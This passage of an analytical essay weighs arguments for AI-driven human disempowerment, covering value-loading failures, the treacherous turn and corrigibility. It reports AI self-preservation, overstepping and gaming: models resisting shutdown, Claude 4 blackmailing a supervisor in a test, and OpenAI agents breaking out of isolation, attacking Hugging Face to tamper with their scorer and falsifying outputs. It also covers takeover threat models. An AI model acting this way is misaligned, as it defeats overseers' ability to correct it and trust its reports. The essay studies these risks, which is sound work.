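Dung claims in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Whether this is true depends partly on when one agent's power reduces another's, which Tarsney leaves for future work. The friends in his pizza example could share power only because they deferred to one another. If they had insisted on different toppings, one friend could have been sure of getting mushrooms only if the others couldn't have prevented it.

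An AI system could therefore gain a great deal of power without reducing ours, as long as it did not want anything we would try to stop. Bales similarly separates power *over* other people from power *to* do things. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so gain the power to do many things, but she also gives her patients the power to live longer. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so to show that people would lose power as an AI gained it, we also need to show that the AI would take things people needed or use its abilities to control them.

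Bales describes three forms that this loss could take. People suffer *domination* if AI systems have illegitimate power over them. The word "illegitimate" excludes cases like a basketball coach who tells players how to train, with their consent and for their benefit. The mere ability to control people illegitimately may count as domination, but Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems use that ability. People suffer *incapacitation* if they lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter or form relationships. They suffer *disenfranchisement* if humans no longer have any influence over how civilisation develops.

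These can occur separately, as some simple cases show.

| Situation | Domination | Incapacitation | Disenfranchisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI employers bully their workers, but people still run their governments | Yes | No | No |
| An AI ruler answers to nobody and keeps people healthy and busy | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems take nearly all resources and ignore people | No | Yes | Yes |
| People run the Earth, and AI systems run the rest of the galaxy | No | No | Mostly |

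Only the loss of nearly all resources would be likely to cause extinction. The employers' bullying would not be an existential catastrophe, since people could still change the law. Rule by the AI might be one if it was permanent and people's lives remained far worse than they could have been.

The divided galaxy is harder to judge. Bales thinks it could happen if AI systems wanted vast resources but cared a little about people, or if they feared human weapons. People would keep their cities, families and governments but have no say in almost everything that happened afterwards.

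*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives figures that suggest how much humanity might lose if it kept only the Earth. If a billion people at a time lived on the Earth for another billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ more human lives. Bostrom estimates that the part of the universe we could reach would support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or about 10³² lives of a hundred years each. If every good life adds equally to the value of the future, keeping only the Earth preserves about one part in 10¹⁶ of that value. A system would give up little by sparing the Earth because it is so small, but for the same reason humanity would keep only a very small share of what it could have had.

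That calculation adds up the value of lives, including those of people who may never exist. Thorstad notes that some philosophers deny that creating people with good lives makes the world better. Someone who agrees with them, or who cares mainly about existing people and the survival of human culture, could regard the divided galaxy as a good outcome.

The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether an event is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom cites Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than that between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war ends human history. By the same reasoning, an AI takeover that killed most people but then failed might be less bad in the long run than one that killed no one but was permanent.

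### The value of a future run by AI systems

Carlsmith gave a 95% probability to his final premise, that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. One could doubt this premise even if disempowerment left no human survivors, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe is not limited to the human species. Bostrom thinks it might be very desirable for our descendants to change so much that they were no longer *Homo sapiens*, and that permanently ruling out any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

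Suppose that an AI system replaces us and develops technology about as far as it can go. This would be an existential catastrophe if the resulting future was dismal and nobody could repair it, an outcome Bostrom calls a *flawed realisation*. A paperclip maximiser that filled the galaxy with paperclips would be an example, because hardly anything of value would have come from its intelligence.

People who expect an AI-run future to be nearly worthless argue that the things we value will not appear unless somebody aims at them. A system whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create friendship, music or curiosity for its own sake, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require conscious experience. Getting most values right might not be enough either. A system whose goals included happiness but not variety might find one pleasant experience and copy it for ever.

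However, the systems might have lives that matter morally. Thorstad says one reason to deny Carlsmith's final premise is that the beings who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are. In Bostrom's largest estimates, most of the future's value comes from minds in computers. If future minds are software, he estimates at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, 10²⁰ times his figure for biological humans. Anyone who uses such numbers to show how much we could lose has accepted that minds need not be biological to be valuable.

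His estimate is for software copies of human brains, though, and a superintelligence with strange goals might have no reason to make any. Its future would be valuable only if the minds it did create mattered morally and had good lives. It might create vast numbers of conscious workers and give them whatever experiences made them most productive. If that meant constant fear, the future would be worse than an empty one, because the workers' suffering would matter morally.

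Uncertainty about whether an AI-run future would be good has a limited effect on Carlsmith's total. Someone who gave such a future a 30% chance of being good enough to avoid existential catastrophe would assign his final premise a probability of 70%. With his other figures unchanged, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.8%. The possibility of a good AI-run future could matter much more to someone who thought that takeover was very likely and that AI systems would probably have good lives.

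If a superintelligence killed eight billion people and then created a flourishing civilisation of its own, the killing would be an atrocity but might not count as an existential catastrophe. Conversely, Bostrom says that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered.

Bales adds that the answer may depend on when we ask. If people and AI systems shared a civilisation, and the systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. But it does not follow that we should create them, because before they exist we would not be denying anyone a vote.

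## Whether value-loading succeeds

Bostrom's conclusion has an exception, since the first superintelligence need not be dangerous if its makers give it the right goals. In much of chapter 8, however, he argues that good intentions and careful testing could still end in failure.

### How a well-meant goal can go wrong

Bostrom focuses mainly on what he calls *malignant* failures. According to *Superintelligence 12*, another summary from the online reading group on his book, a malignant failure involves human extinction, so nobody gets a second try. It can happen only if the project succeeds at almost everything else, because only an extremely competent system could do so much damage. Bostrom expects many other failures to be harmless, since a badly built system will often do very little.

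Whether a mistake is malignant may depend on where it is. A satellite navigation device with its wires connected wrongly probably won't work at all, but one given the wrong address will guide you efficiently to the wrong place. A mistake in a superintelligence's final goal would be like the wrong address, because the rest of the system would still work.

In a *perverse instantiation*, the system achieves the goal its makers stated, but in a way they did not foresee and would hate. The paralysed smiles are one example. If the makers ask for happiness instead of smiles, the system might put electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. In a commentary for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, John Danaher suggests that programmers miss such possibilities because human habits of thought filter them out. Programmers can therefore ban only the methods they think of.

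*Infrastructure profusion* means that a system uses up most of the available resources on a goal that looked harmless. The paperclip maximiser does this, as does an AI that turns the solar system into computers to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Another of Bostrom's examples is a system that maximises its own future reward signal, which, unlike human happiness, is an easy goal to program. The system could seize control of the signal and set it to maximum, but it would still have a use for every resource that might keep it there.

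Bostrom's third category, *mind crime*, covers harm to conscious beings inside the system's own computations, such as simulated people it creates to study psychology and then deletes. A commenter in the reading group pointed out that this doesn't fit Bostrom's definition of a malignant failure, since humans could carry on despite it and it could happen more than once.

Yudkowsky thinks that even a nearly correct set of values could be disastrous. He compares it to a phone number, where dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. But a stew with nine of its ten ingredients is usually still edible. Whether a superintelligence's values would be more like the phone number or the stew depends on which values are missing and how far the system pursues the others.

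### What testing can show

Developers could test a system before giving it power, but Bostrom argues that a system with bad goals would behave well as long as people could shut it down or change it, then act on its real goals once it was strong enough to win. He calls this shift the *treacherous turn*.

The treacherous turn can begin without a plan to deceive anybody. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being useful and pleasant, so its good behaviour in tests is genuine. Once it is more intelligent, it realises that it can achieve the same goal better by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

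Danaher objects that this reply has significant epistemic costs. If a dangerous system would behave just like a safe one, it may seem that no amount of good behaviour could ever reassure us. That is slightly too strong, because some dangerous systems would give themselves away. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a system is dangerous. Half of dangerous systems recognise every test and pass it, the other half fail each test with a probability of 50%, and safe systems always pass. One pass lowers the chance that the system is dangerous to about 24%, and ten passes lower it to about 18%. It can never fall below

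0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18,

however many tests the system passes, because the dangerous systems that remain are the ones that pass on purpose. To get below this limit, developers would need a different kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works inside.

### How developers instil goals now

In Bostrom's account, a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to find a utility function that represents happiness. Developers don't build language models this way. They first train a network to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of human writing. They then train it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and often on people's choices between alternative answers. Many also use reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Each stage adjusts the network's parameters,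 but nobody writes down a final goal at any stage.

Users tell the finished system in English what to do, and its behaviour depends on both the instruction and the tendencies it acquired in training. Optimists about value-loading tend to emphasise how well these systems understand instructions, while pessimists worry about the tendencies.

### Whether understanding an instruction is enough

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed asking the system to make only ten paperclips, without killing people or otherwise disrupting the world. The commenter argued that if the system couldn't understand the instruction not to kill people, there would be no reason to think it could understand "make 10 paperclips" either. Language models, which understand both instructions, have made this proposal look much more practical.

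Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a detailed case for it in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. A *language agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, such agents lived in a simulated town called Smallville. One started the day with the goal of running for office and spent the day talking to its neighbours. By evening, the whole town was discussing its chances.

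You can get a language agent to open chests by telling it to and explaining that keys are useful for this. It will not hoard keys, because the language model encodes the fact that spare keys don't open more chests. You can also tell it not to harm people, and you can read its plans before it carries them out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore think Carlsmith's probabilities are too high for such agents. They illustrate this by reducing the probabilities modestly in one case and greatly in another, both on the assumption that somebody builds AI with general human-level abilities.

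| Carlsmith's premise, in brief | Carlsmith | Modest reduction | Large reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some systems seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged the size of these reductions rather than measuring it. They cut the risk by a factor of five in one case and 200 in the other, and suggest elsewhere in the paper that a factor of about ten would be reasonable.

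Thorstad agrees that dramatic mistakes are easy to imagine if people have to write goals as simple formulas, but he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligence would need to be given goals this way. When he suggested to GPT-4o that it might play a game by collecting keys and ignoring the chests, it replied that this would be counterproductive because the game rewarded opening chests. He expects serious misunderstandings to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

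The obvious reply is that understanding a value is different from having it. A successful con artist understands what honest people expect without sharing their values. People know that evolution gave them a sex drive because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. GPT-4o's answers about the tumours and the keys are mainly evidence of understanding.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a version of this worry in which a future model, GPT-10, secretly pursues its own goals while planning a Valentine's Day party. They think this would be difficult because the model would not know that its outputs were controlling an agent, its parameters would not change while the agent ran, and it would have to store any long-term plan in a memory that people could read.

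This answer applies to agents that people build around an already trained language model. But developers now also train models while the models act as agents, so rewards can shape their behavior in that role. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had warned that commercial pressure would lead developers to invest more in reinforcement learning if language agents performed worse than systems trained that way.

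Some critics argue that language models have proved Bostrom wrong, because they understand what people mean long before they are superintelligent. His defenders reply that he had already allowed for this. They point to page 121 of his book, where he writes that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" but would still pursue happiness as the programmers had coded it.

Bostrom's defenders are right about what a superintelligence would understand, but the critics' better point is about timing. In Bostrom's example, the programmers have to define happiness in code, and by the time the system understands what they meant, it is already committed to their definition. If a system understands happiness while people can still correct it, they can use that understanding to train it and may not need a definition. Later in the book, Bostrom also discusses systems that learn their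 values, so he didn't think hand-coding was the only option. Language models make it much easier to tell a system what people want, but its makers still have to get it to pursue that goal.

### Where training can miss

Training can give an AI the wrong goal in two main ways. *Reward misspecification* happens when developers reward something that differs from what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent earned the reward by turning the red brick upside down instead of stacking it.

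*Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a different goal that works just as well in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. In a simple game, researchers trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields.

The shields were useful only as a means, but the agent had come to treat them as an end. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that a system might come to value power for its own sake in the same way, which would give it a reason to seek power even when power did not help with anything else.

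Language models can also acquire unwanted tendencies in training. When human approval is the reward, they tend to flatter, tailoring their answers to what they expect the user to think. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it also helped when somebody asked how to steal without getting caught. So a clear instruction can bypass reward misspecification when people use a model, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue, but the model's tendencies still come from whatever its developers rewarded.

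More varied training may not solve the problem either. One agent learned to go to the upper right corner of a maze because researchers usually put the cheese there. It still went to that corner even though they had sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training. The agent was very simple, so this result is only weak evidence against Thorstad's expectation that broader experience will help.

None of these mistakes would cause an existential catastrophe. How large a mistake would have to be to cause one depends partly on the system's other goals. Suppose its makers want it to count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000 units, and taking over would gain it at most 10 units of everything else it values. If training goes badly and the system counts disempowerment as a loss of only 100 units, it still has no reason to take over. It would have a reason only if its concern for people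 were less than 1% of what its makers intended.

But an unlimited goal, like the one in the earlier paperclip example, could outweigh even the full concern for people that the makers intended. The catastrophe argument therefore requires either an almost complete loss of that concern or another goal large enough to outweigh it. Training has gone wrong in known cases, but the systems involved had no opportunity to take over the world, so these cases are little evidence of how common mistakes of this size would be.

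If Belrose and Pope are right that networks learn habits instead of pursuing a single goal, a system might have no final goal for its designers to get wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that such a system could still be dangerous. They expect training to produce planning in any generally intelligent system because planning is very useful for so many tasks, and a system that plans can notice that power is useful. Even a system that does not plan could seek power out of habit if this had worked in training. They claim only that this argument is credible, and say that establishing it would require extensive empirical evidence.

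### Instrumental behaviour during training

If rewarding a system for results teaches it to seek power, signs of power-seeking should increase as training continues. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this by comparing 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model with about seven billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts on topics such as evading shutdown, running copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as instrumental behaviour.

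| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferences | 38% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 12% | 5–20% |

The rate rose early in training and then fell to less than half its starting level. Compared with the version after supervised fine-tuning, the final version stopped giving instrumental answers to 13 prompts and started giving them to three. The abstract and the main text report slightly different significance tests, but under all of them a fall this large would be unlikely by chance. Threatening language in some prompts did not explain the pattern. In early results from a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 36% to 22%.

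The peak is less certain than the fall. Alparslan and colleagues had a second language model judge the same answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o 88% of the time on the final version but only 55% of the time at step 200, compared with the 50% expected if both judges had tossed coins.

This is evidence against a simple version of instrumental convergence, in which more training for results always produces more power-seeking. However, this stage rewarded the model on tasks whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics, where resources and survival are little help. A superintelligence might learn from long projects in the real world, where both would help a great deal. The study also measured what a small model wrote, not what it did. Alparslan and colleagues caution that an instrumental answer does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal, and the same caution applies to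 concluding that it lacks the goal when it gives no such answer.

### Whether systems let people shut them down

Developers would not need to get every value right on the first attempt if the system let them correct it. Soares and colleagues call a system *corrigible* if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures, and remains correctable as it changes. Corrigibility may be an easier target than human flourishing, but instrumental convergence suggests that most goals would give a system reason to resist correction.

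The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that an agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it expects to prefer what happens when nobody presses it and also meets six conditions. These are mostly about having consistent preferences and planning ahead. One is that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button in itself and cares only about the results.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, responds with a story about his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but drops it when asked. The dog has a conditional preference to eat the thing unless told to drop it, and an AI system could similarly prefer to finish its work unless somebody asks it to stop. But a dog with this preference might still run off before its owner noticed what was in its mouth, so developers would also need to train the system not to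 prevent people from asking. Thorstad adds that the technical solutions researchers have proposed make systems perform noticeably worse, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

He also reviews experiments on whether current systems resist shutdown. In the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept working between 88% and 95% of the time.

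Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt instructed the models to comply, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if shutdown interfered with its current task lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer that a future system would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, the evidence came from one study of one task, and most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. Finally, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Telling them why they were being shut down also worked, even though the reason was that a more capable system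 was about to replace them.

In this last result, the models seem to have been unsure which of two instructions mattered more, which does not look like instrumental convergence. A system that resisted shutdown to protect its goals should have resisted more when it learned that people were going to wipe it. Thorstad also mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails and used a supervisor's affair to blackmail him into cancelling its shutdown. That is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, although it happened in a single invented scenario.

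These experiments are mainly evidence about whether people could correct a mistake in value-loading. A superintelligence would understand a shutdown request, so it would not repeat the confusion seen in the mathematics test. But its compliance in a test would be less reassuring, because it might comply only to pass.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder, a technology news site, initially reported that the agents did this to steal the solutions to their tasks. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning.

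The investigators found a more complicated motive. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The reason they gave most often was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They had already found a general way to cheat but wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious.

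This is close to the case Bostrom described, in which a system understands what people want but uses that knowledge only to pursue something else. The agents evidently knew that a proper solution would look different, since they worked for days to make the cheating look legitimate. So understanding a task does not reliably make an agent do it as intended, which weakens the case made by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini and by Thorstad. The agents' reasoning was readable, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect of language agents, but readable reasoning prevents harm only if somebody reads it in time and acts.

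The incident also gives some support to instrumental convergence. The agents sought information and access because these would help them get a good score. Some ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which fits Bostrom's point that software with many copies has little reason to protect any one of them. Because the agents cooperated, they did not check each other in the way some people hope several powerful systems would.

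But breaking into a company to pass a test is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted harmful code with a misleading description. More than 7% of the transcripts contained output that agents had deliberately falsified, but in every case the investigators saw, the agent was trying out the technique in a way that was easy to notice. Nothing in Greenblatt's summary suggests that the agents wanted control over people for its own sake, and a high score is a limited goal. The same disregard for limits could be far more dangerous in a superintelligence whose goal kept giving it reasons to acquire more resources.

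The investigation was narrow. Nearly all the data came from a single week. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for only about 5%. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check the company's own report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident. The evidence about the agents' motives also comes from their written reasoning, which can leave things out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an experiment in which a biased question changed older models' answers, but the models' stated reasoning never mentioned the bias.

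METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes similar behaviour in GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The Decoder reported that METR had since documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions.

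The agents in these incidents misbehaved while people could still stop them, so developers have had a warning. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the treacherous turn, in which a system with bad goals gives no sign of them until it can win. The incidents also don't fit Bostrom's story about the years before superintelligence, in which AI becomes steadily safer as it becomes more intelligent and critics lose credibility.

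However, a warning helps only if developers fix the underlying problem. If they punish the cheating they can see, a system might learn to stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat where nobody looks. Both would produce the same improvement in tests. Suppose training corrects 90% of systems that cheat and teaches the other 10% to hide it. If half of all systems cheated before this training, 5% would still cheat afterwards, and every system would look honest.

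### When the makers' goals are the danger

Value-loading could also work perfectly and still lead to disaster if the makers wanted something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an aligned system would serve the people who controlled it, even if their aims were thoughtless or malicious. A small group with a near-monopoly on such systems might be able to take control of humanity. The group would need systems that reliably did what it wanted, so many current alignment techniques plausibly make this kind of misuse easier.

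The possibility of permanent tyranny could raise the total risk considerably. The earlier illustration put the probability of catastrophe at 0.02 if value-loading succeeded and 0.9 if it failed. If tyranny raised the first figure to 0.1, a 90% chance of successful value-loading would leave a total risk of 18% instead of about 11%. Half of that 18% would come from systems that had the goals their makers intended.

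Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some ways of aligning AI would not, in principle, increase the risk of misuse. They also recommend better governance and control methods that work regardless of a system's goals. Another option is to build a system that refuses to help anyone seize power, whatever its operators tell it, but a system that ignored orders would be harder to correct if its makers had got its other values wrong.
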